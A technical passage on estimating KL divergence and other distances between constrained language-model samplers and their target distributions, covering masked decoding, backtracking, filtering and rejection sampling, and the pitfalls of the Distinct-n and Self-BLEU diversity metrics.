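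An ordinary softmax generator trained to meet the constraint can still write forbidden texts, so k3 is formally unbiased for it. But r averages 1 only because rare forbidden texts have enormous values of r. Most samples contain none of these texts and give an estimate that is too low by up to a nat, while a sample that contains one can give an estimate that is far too high.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, trained a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and estimated its divergence from the model before this training. Using 512 prompts and 4,000 continuations per prompt, the plain estimator gave 6.76 nats and k3 gave 6.28. With one continuation per prompt, the standard deviation was 0.16 for the plain estimator and 2.54 for k3. They attribute k3's large spread to negative reviews, which the earlier model wrote often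 and the trained model almost never writes. They attribute its bias to numerical instability, but a sample that lacked most of these negative reviews would also lower the estimate.

The texts must also come from the model being evaluated. According to *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, PyTorch's documentation page for its implementation, k3 still gives a non-negative divergence on tokens from any other source, but it no longer estimates either KL divergence. Yao and colleagues point out that the texts used during training often come from a slightly older version of the model. A final evaluation therefore needs fresh texts.

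Amini and colleagues propose an estimator that uses more of what the models compute. At every position in a sampled text, both models produce a full distribution over the next token, but the plain estimator uses only the two probabilities of the token that was drawn. Their Rao-Blackwellized estimator, named after a classical method for reducing variance, works as follows:

1. Draw a text from the generator.
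2. At each position, take both models' next-token distributions given the text so far, and compute the exact KL divergence between them by summing over the vocabulary.
3. Add up these divergences over all positions.
4. Average the totals over the sampled texts.

The result is unbiased, and it is never negative because no term in the sum is. It takes little extra computation, since the models already produce these distributions. In the film-review test, the new estimator also gave 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.11 instead of 0.16. This is about half the variance, so it needs about half as many texts for the same precision. Adding Schulman's correction term with the best possible coefficient, instead of the fixed coefficient in k3, brought no visible improvement.

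Amini and colleagues also state as a theorem that the Rao-Blackwellized estimator's variance is never larger than the plain estimator's. This is true at each individual position but can fail for the sum over positions, because errors at different positions may cancel in the plain estimator. The three-bit example is a counterexample if the generator matches the target perfectly. The plain log ratio is then log(8/3), or 0.981, for each of the three strings, so one draw gives the exact answer. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator gives 0.750 for 001 and 010 and 1.443 for 100, which averages to 0.981 over the three strings with a standard deviation of 0.33.

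The exception matters because good generators come close to it. Under a pointwise constraint, the log ratio to the base model becomes nearly constant as the generator approaches the target. Evaluators can compute both estimators on the same texts and compare their spread.

### Bounded alternatives

The total variation distance and the Jensen–Shannon divergence are finite for any pair of distributions. The second compares each distribution with the average of the two:

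JS(p, π) = ½ KL(p‖½(p + π)) + ½ KL(π‖½(p + π)).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to log 2, or 0.69 nats. Go and colleagues leave the two factors of ½ out of their printed formula, so its maximum is 1.39 nats. Comparing values between papers therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation are both f-divergences, a family that also includes the two KL divergences. Each f-divergence averages a convex function f of the probability ratio. For each one, Go and colleagues list a constant that gives the penalty per unit of probability the generator places on texts the target excludes. The constant is infinite for the reverse KL, log 2 for their version of Jensen–Shannon, 0.5 for total variation, and zero for the forward KL, which violations raise only indirectly.

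The table shows all the measures for the earlier examples. For the half-missing generator, we assume that one base-model text in a hundred meets the constraint.

| Generator | KL(π‖a) | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, three bits | 0 | 0.98 | infinite | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Masked decoder | 1.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Always 001 | 2.08 | infinite | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
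| Half-missing generator | 5.30 | 6.21 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

Among the three-bit generators, the masked decoder is closest to the target by every measure. Of the other two, the base model is closer by forward KL and the generator that always writes 001 is closer by reverse KL, while the bounded measures give them similar distances from the target.

The two bounded measures, total variation distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence, change little when a generator far from the target improves. If the target requires a word that the base model uses in one text out of a thousand, the base model's total variation distance from the target is 0.999. For a generator that uses the word ten times as often, in otherwise correct proportions, the distance is 0.99. The Jensen–Shannon divergence falls only from 0.69 to 0.67, but the forward KL falls from 6.9 to 4.6 nats. The bounded measures also have Z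 inside the absolute value or the logarithm, so an error in Z affects generators differently and can change their ranking. It cannot change the ranking under either KL divergence. Both bounded measures are also estimated as zero if we estimate them, and Z, from the texts of the generator that misses half the target.

In 2023, Go and colleagues tested how much the choice of measure matters in practice, mostly on the smallest GPT-2. They trained models to minimize the forward KL, the reverse KL, total variation or Jensen–Shannon, and evaluated each model with all the measures that were finite for its target. In the sentiment experiment, the model trained on the reverse KL was by far the best on that measure but did poorly on the other three. The remaining models improved on all four measures, and the one trained on Jensen–Shannon did best overall.

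In most of the other experiments, the models ranked almost the same on every measure, with the same one or few at the top. When the constraint was a required word, the model trained on the forward KL finished behind the others even on the forward KL. Go and colleagues suspect that its training updates were too noisy. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, since they had chosen the training settings specifically for this method.

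In one further test, the measures gave conflicting results on whether a single model was getting closer to its target. The task was to turn a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews back into the original GPT-2, so the target was an ordinary language model and no constraint made the reverse KL infinite. The model trained on the forward KL slowly improved on forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon, but its total variation distance from the target grew.

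## How is closeness measured when the constraint is enforced during decoding?

Many systems enforce the constraint during decoding without changing the model, usually by token masking. At each step, a checker determines which tokens can still lead to a valid output. The decoder sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, α, the allowed mass at that step. Dang and colleagues name the OpenAI API and the open-source libraries Outlines and XGrammar as systems that work this way.

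A masked decoder never writes a token that rules out a valid output, and it can stop only when the text is complete. Every output it finishes is therefore valid. A text can still be invalid if it reaches the length limit first, because most masks allow any beginning that has a valid continuation, however long. In a function-calling test with a limit of 128 tokens, Dang and colleagues found that a sampler using such masks produced valid JSON in only about 95% of cases.

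### The importance weight of a masked output

A decoder that produces only valid strings can still produce them with the wrong probabilities. In the three-bit example, where a valid string contains exactly one 1, the masked decoder starts with 1 half the time, but it would do so only a third of the time if it matched the target distribution.

The size of the error follows from the allowed masses. The decoder divides each token's probability by that step's α, so a valid text of T tokens has the probability

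π(x) = a(x)/(α₁ · α₂ · … · α_T).

For a valid text, P(x) equals a(x), so the importance weight P(x)/π(x) is the product of the α values. In the example, 001 and 010 each have one step at which only one of two equally likely bits is allowed, so each has weight 1/2. The string 100 has two such steps, so its weight is 1/4. These weights match the earlier calculation, and their average over the decoder's outputs is Z = 3/8.

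If w stands for this product, the reverse KL divergence from the target is

KL(π‖p) = log E_π[w] − E_π[log w].

Here that is −0.981 + 1.040 = 0.059 nats, as before. The decoder computes every α anyway, so logging them is enough to estimate its distance from the target. The distance depends on how much the product w varies across valid texts, so it is zero if w is the same for all of them, even if w is tiny.

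Since no α exceeds 1, a masked decoder gives every valid text at least as much probability as the base model does. Its forward KL is therefore at most −log Z, which is the base model's forward KL. Its weights also lie between 0 and 1, so its estimate of Z is never noisier than the fraction of valid texts in the same number of base-model samples.

The estimate can still be far too low. Suppose the base model chooses one opening 99.9% of the time and then finishes validly once in a million, but always finishes validly after the other opening. Nearly all of the target's probability is then on outputs that start with the rare opening. A thousand masked samples have a 37% chance of including none of these outputs, in which case all the weights are equal and the estimated reverse KL is 0, while the true value is 6.9 nats.

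### Where the distortion arises

*AdapTrack* (Yongmin Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case of this kind, in which a programmer using version 2.0 of the PyTorch software library wants a function that computes the rank of a matrix. The model gives a probability of 57.44% to matrix_rank, which that version no longer has, 19.21% to its replacement, linalg.matrix_rank, and 0.20% to matrix_power, which computes something else. Under the target, the replacement is 96 times as likely as matrix_power, but the masked decoder writes matrix_power 57.70% of the time and the replacement 20.12%.

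The mask allows the opening "matrix_" because other valid function names start with it. It then removes "rank", which holds 99.59% of the probability at that point, so the allowed mass is only 0.004. The decoder cannot go back and change the opening.

An exact sampler would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the text will end up valid after that token. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, call this chance the survival probability. They prove that masking gives the correct next-token distribution if and only if all the allowed tokens have the same survival probability. In the three-bit example, the survival probability is 1/2 after a first bit of 0 and 1/4 after a first bit of 1. At each later step, either only one bit is allowed or both have the same survival probability, so the whole divergence of 0.059 nats comes from the first bit.

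Alpay and Senturk also show that the reverse KL at one step is at most the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest survival probabilities. This bound can be loose. In their example, the only valid texts are "a" and "ba". The base model starts with "a" 60% of the time and then finishes validly with probability 0.1. It starts with "b" 40% of the time and then finishes validly with probability 0.01. The masked decoder also starts with "b" 40% of the time, but the target does so only 6% of the time. The bound is log 10, or 2.3 nats, while the actual divergence is 0.47 nats.

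### Distance from the target and distance from the base model

Some recent work instead measures KL(π‖a), the divergence from the unconstrained model. For a masked decoder, this is the sum of log(1/α) over the decoding steps, averaged over the decoder's outputs. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) calls it the projection tax and treats it as the distortion caused by the constraint. By the Pythagorean identity, however, it also includes −log Z, the smallest divergence possible for any generator that always meets the constraint.

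| Masked decoder | KL(π‖a) | Unavoidable part, −log Z | KL(π‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must open with a brace that has a 1% probability | 4.61 | 4.61 | 0 |
| Three-bit example | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| Texts "a" and "ba" | 3.22 | 2.75 | 0.47 |

The first row is typical of JSON. If every valid output has to start with the same brace, the low α at that step is the same factor in every product, so it cancels. The decoder moves 4.61 nats away from the base model but matches the target exactly.

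This affects how we read the results of Reddy and colleagues, who are mainly concerned with accuracy. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 76.0% correctly with a plain prompt, 70.8% when the prompt also described the JSON format, and 47.6% when masking enforced that format. Letting the model write an unconstrained draft, then produce the masked output with the draft in its context, raised accuracy to 58.6%. The same method raised a one-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, from 15.2% to 39.0%.

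The draft makes the required format more probable under the model. In a separate analysis on MATH500, the reported allowed mass rose from 0.46 to 0.82 for the small Llama model and from 0.79 to 0.87 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Among sampled drafts, the sum of log α correlated at 0.71 with whether the final answer was correct.

None of these numbers measures the distance from the target. A lower projection tax may mean less distortion, or just a higher Z. The draft also changes the target, because the base model is now conditioned on the draft. Some of the original loss in accuracy may come from the original target itself. If a model reasons badly when it has to start in JSON, rejection sampling from it would return the same bad answers, so a decoder could be very close to its target and still get most problems wrong. Reporting the logarithm of the average product of the α values beside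 the average logarithm would separate distortion from the part of the tax that is unavoidable.

### Backtracking and looking ahead

AdapTrack, Li and colleagues' method, lets the decoder revise earlier tokens. It estimates each opening's survival probability, starting at 1 and lowering the estimate whenever the checker rules out a continuation. In the PyTorch example, ruling out "rank" lowers the probability of "matrix" from 60.46% to 0.55%. The decoder therefore keeps "matrix" with probability 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise deletes it and tries another token.

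The accompanying proof covers only the relative probabilities of outputs the search has already explored. The algorithm still treats every continuation of an unexplored branch as valid. We worked through the three-bit example by hand and found that a first run returns 100 with probability 5/18, or 28%, compared with 33% under the target distribution and 50% under the masked decoder. This removes most of the masked decoder's error, reducing the forward KL from 0.057 to 0.007 nats.

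Li and colleagues measured closeness on four tasks with Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. The model had to generate string-processing programs, loop invariants (conditions that stay true throughout a program's loop), parse trees of English sentences, and five-bit strings that had to be 00000 or start with 1. They drew 2,000 outputs per problem, or 100 for the five-bit task. They compared AdapTrack with masking and with ASAp, an earlier method that records dead ends but uses them only for later outputs.

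| KL(π‖a) in nats | Masking | ASAp | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| String programs | 11.37 | 12.05 | 9.31 |
| Loop invariants | 7.13 | 7.76 | 7.04 |
| Parse trees | 19.86 | 19.85 | 16.86 |
| Five-bit strings | 23.05 | 19.87 | 19.53 |
| Weighted average | 11.46 | 11.90 | 9.97 |

These too are divergences from the unconstrained model, and Li and colleagues point out that they differ from the divergences from the target by an unknown constant that depends on Z. The constant is the same for all methods on a given problem, so the differences between methods are meaningful. On average, AdapTrack is about 1.5 nats closer to the target than masking. But the table doesn't show whether AdapTrack's remaining distance is 0.1 nats or 5. Finding that distance would require an estimate of Z for each problem, for example from the α products of the masked decoder.

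The effect on usefulness can be large. On a task that required calling older TensorFlow functions by their new names, DeepSeek Coder (6.7 billion parameters) gave the exact name in 11.0% of cases with masking and 50.6% with AdapTrack. AdapTrack needed roughly 60% more calls to the model. Both results are for greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step, so they don't measure the distribution of sampled outputs.

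Dang and colleagues avoid backtracking by looking ahead. They represent the constraint as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a text token by token. For each state, they compute beforehand whether a valid ending is reachable within the remaining tokens. Masking tokens that would make a valid ending unreachable guarantees a valid output within the limit. This takes about 10% more time than unconstrained generation, compared with 8% for ordinary masking.

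Their second method also estimates how likely a valid ending is. They train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler sequence model, to imitate the language model, and sum the probabilities it gives to all valid endings. This sum approximates the survival probability, but generation takes three to ten times as long as it does without constraints.

Some approximation is unavoidable in general. Kim and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, there are efficient base models and easily checked constraints for which no efficient token-by-token model matches the target. In their construction, the base model writes a hard puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and the constraint accepts only correct solutions. A model that matched the target would give a puzzle positive probability only if the puzzle had a solution, so computing that probability would show whether a solution exists.

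Dang and colleagues correct the remaining errors with sequential Monte Carlo, which resamples parallel texts (particles) by weight. If the proposal is a masked decoder and the score is the prefix probability under the base model, the weight at each step is α. The output distribution approaches the target as the number of particles grows, and a better proposal needs fewer particles to get close. The table gives the share of database queries that returned the right result with Llama-3.1-8B.

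| Particles | Ordinary masking | Masking within the token limit | With the hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 56.2% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 69.0% | 69.1% |

With one particle there is no correction, and the most elaborate proposal does worst. Dang and colleagues do not report a measure of divergence from the target. Their evidence of convergence on function calling is that accuracy approaches that of rejection sampling. Matching accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for matching the target, because accuracy is only one moment of the distribution, and two quite different distributions can share it.

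### Discarding invalid outputs

Filtering whole texts is easier to analyze. Kim and colleagues use the name GUARD for their method of filtering the texts of a generator π trained towards the target. As before, s is the acceptance rate and π₊ the filtered sampler. Filtering divides the probability of every valid text by s, so

KL(π₊‖π) = −log s.

This is also the gap between the forward KL of the trained generator and that of the filtered sampler. KL(p‖π) therefore limits both the distortion and the number of rejected draws. If KL(p‖π) is 1 nat, the filtered sampler is at most 1 nat from the target and accepts at least 37% of texts.

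Filtering also makes the reverse KL finite, because the filtered sampler produces only texts that have positive probability under the target. The forward KL remains finite because a softmax generator gives every valid text some probability. To evaluate π₊, we compute a text's probability under the generator and divide it by an estimate of s.

In the "amazing" experiment with Gemma-2B, training cut the number of draws per valid text from 435 to about 2.4. A second experiment used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on short stories. Given two negative opening sentences, it had to write a story whose last sentence scored above 0.98 on a positivity classifier. The acceptance rate rose from 0.5% to 30.6%, or from one valid text per 200 draws to one per 3.3.

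Kim and colleagues compared several ways to obtain the generator. Sampling from the base model yielded little data for fine-tuning, because few of its texts pass the filter. Fine-tuning also eventually stopped improving the generator, which they attribute to the growing gap between the generator and the base model that supplied the texts. Distributional policy gradient training, which samples from the generator as it improves, ended closer to the target in both tasks. Prompting alone left the filtered texts far from the target, but starting the policy gradient training with texts from the prompted model gave the best results. With 800,000 training samples on the "amazing" task, this combination beat every fine-tuned version on both acceptance and closeness.

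### Discarding overrepresented outputs too

The filter accepts every valid text, so it can't correct the proportions among them. Classical rejection sampling does this by accepting a text x from the proposal q with probability P(x)/(β·q(x)), but it needs a constant β at least as large as every ratio P(x)/q(x). For language models this maximum is usually unknown or enormous. Quasi-rejection sampling, which Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2022) introduced in *An Approximate Sampler for Energy-Based Models with Divergence Diagnostics*, allows any positive β and accepts x with probability

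min(1, P(x)/(β·q(x))).

Multiplying by q(x) shows that the output distribution is proportional to min(P(x), β·q(x)). Texts whose ratio P(x)/q(x) is below β appear in the right proportions to one another, and those above it remain too rare. If Z_β is the sum of min(P(x), β·q(x)) over all texts, the acceptance rate is Z_β/β and the total variation distance from the target is at most 1 − Z_β/Z. As β approaches zero, the method becomes the plain filter.

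With the masked three-bit decoder as the proposal, the ratios are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, which gives the following exchange between acceptance and accuracy.

| β | Acceptance rate | Share of 001, 010 and 100 | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 100% | 25%, 25%, 50% | 0.057 |
| 3/8 | 83% | 30%, 30%, 40% | 0.009 |
| 1/2 | 75% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0 |

A larger β would only waste draws. Kruszewski and colleagues used the same method, quasi-rejection sampling, to come within 0.08 nats of the "amazing" target by keeping only 10% of the texts.

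The trade-off between acceptance rate and divergence is much worse if the proposal gives too little probability to part of the target. For the earlier generator that almost never puts the required word late in a text, a β that keeps 1% of texts raises the share of late-word texts from one in a million to one in ten thousand. The forward KL falls from 6.2 to 3.9 nats, but matching the target exactly would require keeping only one text in 500,000. One batch from the proposal is enough to estimate acceptance and divergence for every β, but if that batch contained no late-word texts, even the smallest β would look exact.

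### Samplers whose output probabilities are unknown

So far we could compute π(x), at least up to a constant, for every generator except AdapTrack, ASAp and sequential Monte Carlo. We can't compute it for Markov chain Monte Carlo either. In the variant that Kim and colleagues tried, independent Metropolis–Hastings, the sampler keeps a current text x and draws a candidate y from the generator. It moves to y with probability min(1, w(y)/w(x)), where w is the importance weight. After enough moves the current text follows the target distribution, but they found that this happened very slowly, and each move takes at least as much computation as one run of their filter.

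The probability π(x) that such a chain ends on a text x is a sum over all the paths that lead to x. For sequential Monte Carlo, the sum is over all the particle histories that could produce x. These sums are too large to compute for real models. Both KL divergences contain log π(x), so neither can be computed directly.

The average of log P(x) over the sampler's outputs can still be computed, but it is only part of the reverse KL. The missing part is the entropy, which measures how spread out the outputs are. A sampler that always returned the single most probable valid text would have the best possible average of log P(x).

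When there are few possible outputs, one can estimate π(x) by counting samples. Li and colleagues describe their divergences as those of "the distribution formed by the samples", which implies that each output's probability is its share of the sample. This works for the five-bit task, which has only 17 valid strings. But suppose a target spreads its probability evenly over a million outputs. A perfect sampler would produce almost 2,000 different outputs in 2,000 draws, each with an apparent probability of 1/2,000, so its estimated divergence from the target would be about 6.2 nats instead of 0. A sampler limited to 2,000 of those outputs, sampled evenly, would have a true divergence of 6.2 nats and an estimated one of about 6.8. On tasks with many plausible outputs, counting therefore overstates the divergence of diverse samplers and hides most of the difference between them and samplers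 that produce far fewer outputs.

Moments can still be measured for any sampler. The difference between a yes/no property's share in the outputs and its share in the target is a lower bound on the total variation distance, and the earlier two-group inequality gives a lower bound on the KL divergence. In the five-bit task, 00000 should have a share of about 1/17 if the base model gives all strings equal probability, but a masked decoder gives it about 1/2. The total variation distance is therefore at least 0.44, and the reverse KL is at least 0.75 nats. If the shares had been equal, the outputs could still have differed from the target in other properties.

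Another advantage of sequential Monte Carlo is that it estimates Z, so when exact target samples exist, the gap between the upper and lower bounds on log Z is an upper limit on the sampler's distance from the target.

### Why truncated sampling makes the forward KL infinite

Deployed generators often use top-p sampling, which also masks tokens but chooses them using the model's own probabilities. Any text that contains a masked token has probability zero. The target normally gives some of these texts positive probability, so the forward KL is infinite, even if it is small for the same model under plain sampling.

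The formulas for masking also give the amount of probability that truncation removes. If truncation removes exactly 10% of the probability at each of 40 steps, the texts the sampler can still write make up 0.9^40, or 1.5%, of the model's distribution. The sampler's reverse KL from the untruncated model is −40 · log 0.9, or 4.2 nats. If truncation removes only 1% per step, those texts make up 67% of the distribution, and the reverse KL is 0.4 nats.

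A forward KL computed from the full softmax therefore describes a different generator from the one users get. To save time in their general code-generation tests, Li and colleagues used a form of top-p sampling that checked tokens from most to least likely and treated any left unchecked as invalid. Their proof that the output is undistorted does not cover this version.

An evaluation of the deployed sampler has to use its renormalized probabilities and a measure that stays finite, such as total variation distance or, for a filtered generator, the reverse KL. Truncating the base model in the same way before defining the target usually still leaves the forward KL infinite, because the two models rank tokens differently and the truncated base model will keep some tokens that the truncated generator has removed.

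## What do Distinct-n and Self-BLEU measure, and what do they miss?

Diversity scores need only the generated texts, not probabilities or an estimate of Z, so they work for any sampler, even one whose output probabilities can't be computed. Distinct-n counts the different n-word sequences (n-grams) in the texts, and Self-BLEU measures how much the texts overlap with one another.

### Computing both scores by hand

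Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams divided by the number of all n-grams. Take three generated texts:

- A: the food was amazing
- B: the view was amazing
- C: the food was cold

The three outputs contain 12 words in total, six of them different, so Distinct-1 is 6/12, or 0.5. They contain nine two-word sequences, six of them different, so Distinct-2 is 6/9, or about 0.67.

*Texygen* (Zhu, Lu et al., 2018) introduced Self-BLEU to detect generators that keep producing the same few sentences. It is based on BLEU, which compares a machine translation with reference translations. For each n-gram length from one word up to a maximum, BLEU calculates the share of a text's n-grams that also occur in at least one reference, then takes the geometric mean of these shares. A repeated n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference where it is most frequent, and texts shorter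 than their references lose points. Self-BLEU scores each generated text using all the others as references, then averages the scores.

With a maximum of two words, the calculation for the three texts is as follows.

| Text | Words found in the others | Two-word sequences found | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4/4 | 3/3 | 1.00 |
| B | 3/4 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| C | 3/4 | 2/3 | 0.71 |

The average, Self-BLEU-2, is 0.74. Text A scores a perfect 1, although it copies neither B nor C, because together they contain all its words and word pairs.

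Some papers instead compute BLEU for each pair of texts and average over the pairs. The pairs here score 0.50 (A and B), 0.71 (A and C) and 0 (B and C), so the average is 0.40. B and C score 0 because they share two words but no two-word sequence, and BLEU's geometric mean is zero if any of its n-gram precisions is zero.

### Repetition within a text and repetition across texts

Distinct-n can be computed for one text or for a set of texts. *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026) divides the number of distinct n-grams in a single story by the total number of n-grams in that story. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) pools the n-grams of ten outputs for the same prompt. Pooling makes the score reflect repetition between texts as well as within them. In our example, each text has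 a within-text Distinct-1 of 1, but the pooled Distinct-1 is 0.5.

Khalifa and colleagues computed Distinct-n within each text and added Self-BLEU to measure diversity across the whole set. In the "very positive" experiment, they sampled 10,000 texts from each of several trained models and counted how often each text occurred. These counts show why they needed both metrics. The table gives the counts for three models trained on rewards, along with scores we calculated from the counts and the printed excerpts.

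| Model trained to maximize | Copies among 10,000 texts | Distinct-1 within a printed text | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score P(x) | 10,000 of one text | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The classifier's verdict, minus a penalty for leaving the base model | 4,418 and 3,560 of two texts | 1.00 | At least 0.80 |
| The classifier's verdict alone | 1 of each printed text | 0.57 | Not determined by the counts |

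The first model wrote only one sentence, "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" Its ten words are all different, so each of the 10,000 copies has a perfect within-text score, and so does the average. Self-BLEU is 1 because every text has an exact copy among its references. The second model wrote the same sentence 4,418 times and another one 3,560 times, so about 80% of its texts score 1. Averaging over pairs would be less sensitive, because two randomly chosen texts are copies of each other only about 32% of the time.

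The third model failed in the opposite way. One of its texts, "High quality performance high quality performance product", has four different words out of seven. This text occurred only once, so counting exact copies would not reveal the repetition within it, but within-text Distinct-1 does.

The two scores can also indicate opposite changes in diversity. In another comparison by Khalifa and colleagues, CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that uses a control code to set its style, wrote 500 continuations in a positive tone. Halving the sampling temperature (which makes likely tokens even more likely) and penalizing repeated words raised within-text Distinct-1 from 0.82 to 0.90, meaning that individual texts became more varied. But Self-BLEU-5 also rose, from 0.90 to 0.97, because the texts became more similar to one another. The share of texts classified as positive rose from 28% to 78%,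 so some of the added similarity may come from meeting the constraint more often.

Removing duplicate outputs before computing Distinct-n and Self-BLEU can completely hide a collapse. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) takes this step. For the models above, it would reduce 10,000 texts to one in the first case and 7,978 to two in the second. An evaluation that removes duplicates should therefore report how many it removed.

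### Why Distinct-n falls with length

Longer texts repeat more words even if the writer's vocabulary stays the same. Suppose a generator picks each word at random from a vocabulary of ten. A five-word text has 4.1 different words on average, for a Distinct-1 of 0.82. A 20-word text has 8.8, for a Distinct-1 of 0.44. Pooling more texts also lowers Distinct-1. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 2,048 pooled texts of 40 tokens each cannot have a Distinct-1 above 0.61.

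Psychologists knew this problem in the 1940s from studies of children's speech, in which the ratio fell as a child talked more. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, propose a correction called expectation-adjusted Distinct (EAD). It replaces the total number of tokens C with the number of different tokens one would expect if every token in a vocabulary of size V were equally likely:

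EAD = N / (V · [1 − (1 − 1/V)^C]),

where N is the observed number of different tokens. The generator with ten words now averages 1 at both lengths.

Liu and colleagues tested the correction on ten dialogue systems. Crowdworkers rated sets of responses from each system for diversity. The correction raised Distinct's rank correlation with these ratings from 0.42 to 0.62 on one dataset and from 0.62 to 0.65 on the other. With only ten systems, gains of this size could be due to chance. The effect of the correction is easier to see in two systems that both had a Distinct score of 2.35%. The one that wrote longer responses scored higher on both EAD and the human ratings.

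The correction also has little effect when C is much smaller than V, because the denominator is then almost equal to C and EAD is almost the same as Distinct-1. For ten outputs of 300 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the two differ by only 3%. For longer n-grams, *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* replaces V with Vⁿ, the number of possible n-grams. For bigrams, Vⁿ is 2.5 billion, so the correction has almost no effect at ordinary sample sizes, even though repetition still increases with length.

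Real words are also far from equally likely. Liu and colleagues found that EAD stayed stable across lengths on large open-domain collections but still fell with length on Twitter data. They advise checking whether EAD changes with length on the training data before using it.

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) uses four other corrections, including a moving average, which computes the ratio in windows of a fixed number of words. The simplest remedy is to compare texts of equal length, but truncation can change the ranking. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib et al., 2024) compared news summaries by six models using a compression ratio, the size of the pooled text divided by its compressed size. More repetitive text has a higher ratio. For full summaries, StableLM was the most repetitive (2.72, against 2.54 for Llama-2).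 When all summaries were truncated to the length of the shortest, Llama-2 was the most repetitive (2.96, against 2.39 for StableLM). Truncation leaves mostly openings, so a model with a stock opening phrase looks more repetitive than before.

Constrained generators usually write texts of a fixed maximum length, which reduces this problem unless training teaches a model to stop early.

### Why Self-BLEU values from different papers are not comparable

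Four settings strongly affect Self-BLEU: the maximum n-gram length, the number of texts, the tokenization and the implementation.

Zhu and colleagues measured a Self-BLEU score of 0.916 for an ordinary language model trained on image captions when they compared word sequences of up to two words, and 0.408 with sequences of up to five. The maximum length can also change how systems rank. SeqGAN looks slightly less diverse than TextGAN at two words (0.950 against 0.942) but much more diverse at five (0.489 against 0.746).

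Self-BLEU depends on the number of texts because each text is scored against all the others. If a phrase occurs in one text out of a thousand, the chance of finding it in at least one reference is 0.9% in a set of 10 texts, 39% in a set of 500, and more than 99.9% in a set of 10,000. Self-BLEU therefore rises with sample size even if the generator stays the same. The version that averages over pairs doesn't have this problem.

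Tokenization changes what an n-gram is. If a tokenizer splits long words into pieces, five tokens may cover only three words, and short sequences recur more often. Scores therefore tend to be higher on a model's own tokens than on whole words.

*Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports finding no standard implementation of Self-BLEU and very significant differences between the versions in use. It also suggests that the original code counts each sentence among its own references. Code that did this for every sentence would give each one a score of 1, so it can't have produced the values of 0.408 and 0.489.

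These differences explain how published Self-BLEU values can be close to 0 or close to 1 for texts of ordinary variety. Shaib and colleagues, who describe Self-BLEU as a similarity between pairs, found values between 0 and 0.047 for summaries of different news articles. Two such summaries rarely share a four-word sequence. In the CTRL comparison, the 500 continuations all started from one of a few short prompts, and every system scored at least 0.90.

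Self-BLEU is also slow because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of texts. Shaib and colleagues estimated that scores of this type would take 48 to 800 hours to compute for about 50,000 instructions. Evaluators therefore often use a subsample and need to report its size.

### Random words and word frequencies

A generator that picks every token at random gets nearly perfect diversity scores. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a text of 40 random tokens has a within-text Distinct-1 of 0.9996 on average, and the Self-BLEU of a moderately sized sample is close to 0. EAD averages exactly 1, because it divides the number of distinct tokens by the number expected in a random text of the same length.

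Such a generator is far from any sensible target. It gives every 40-token text a log probability of −433, whereas the target gives a typical text about −120, assuming three nats per token. The forward KL is therefore about 313 nats. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) uses the same example to show that very poor text can be highly diverse. Distinct-n also fails to detect less extreme damage, since shuffling the words of a text leaves its Distinct-1 unchanged and usually raises its Distinct-2.

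Khalifa and colleagues supplement the two scores with a plot of token frequency against frequency rank, with the most frequent token first. For each training method, they used 4,000 texts that met the constraint from each of 17 experiments. A longer tail means the texts use more rare tokens. Their own method, which trains towards the target, had the longest tail. The model trained on P(x) concentrated on a single text in almost all experiments, and the one with the penalty lacked variety in five of them.

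Filtering first makes this comparison fairer than one on raw outputs, because a generator can't gain variety by ignoring the constraint. The plot also shows where in the vocabulary the loss occurs, which a single number does not. But the plot ignores word order and the boundaries between texts. For example, copying every text in a sample once doubles all the counts but leaves the relative frequencies unchanged.

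### The target's own score as the yardstick

Distinct-n and Self-BLEU have no known ideal value, unlike KL divergence from the target, which is ideally 0. The usual labels, "higher is better" for Distinct-n and "lower is better" for Self-BLEU, are wrong for a constrained generator, though Khalifa and colleagues use them.

The three-bit example, where a valid string contains exactly one 1, illustrates this. A simple measure of self-similarity is the chance that two independently drawn strings are identical. It is 12.5% for the base model, 33.3% for the target, 37.5% for the masked decoder and 100% for the generator that always writes 001. The base model is the most diverse, but most of its strings are invalid. Since the right value is the target's 33.3%, a lower value is as much a sign of error as a higher one.

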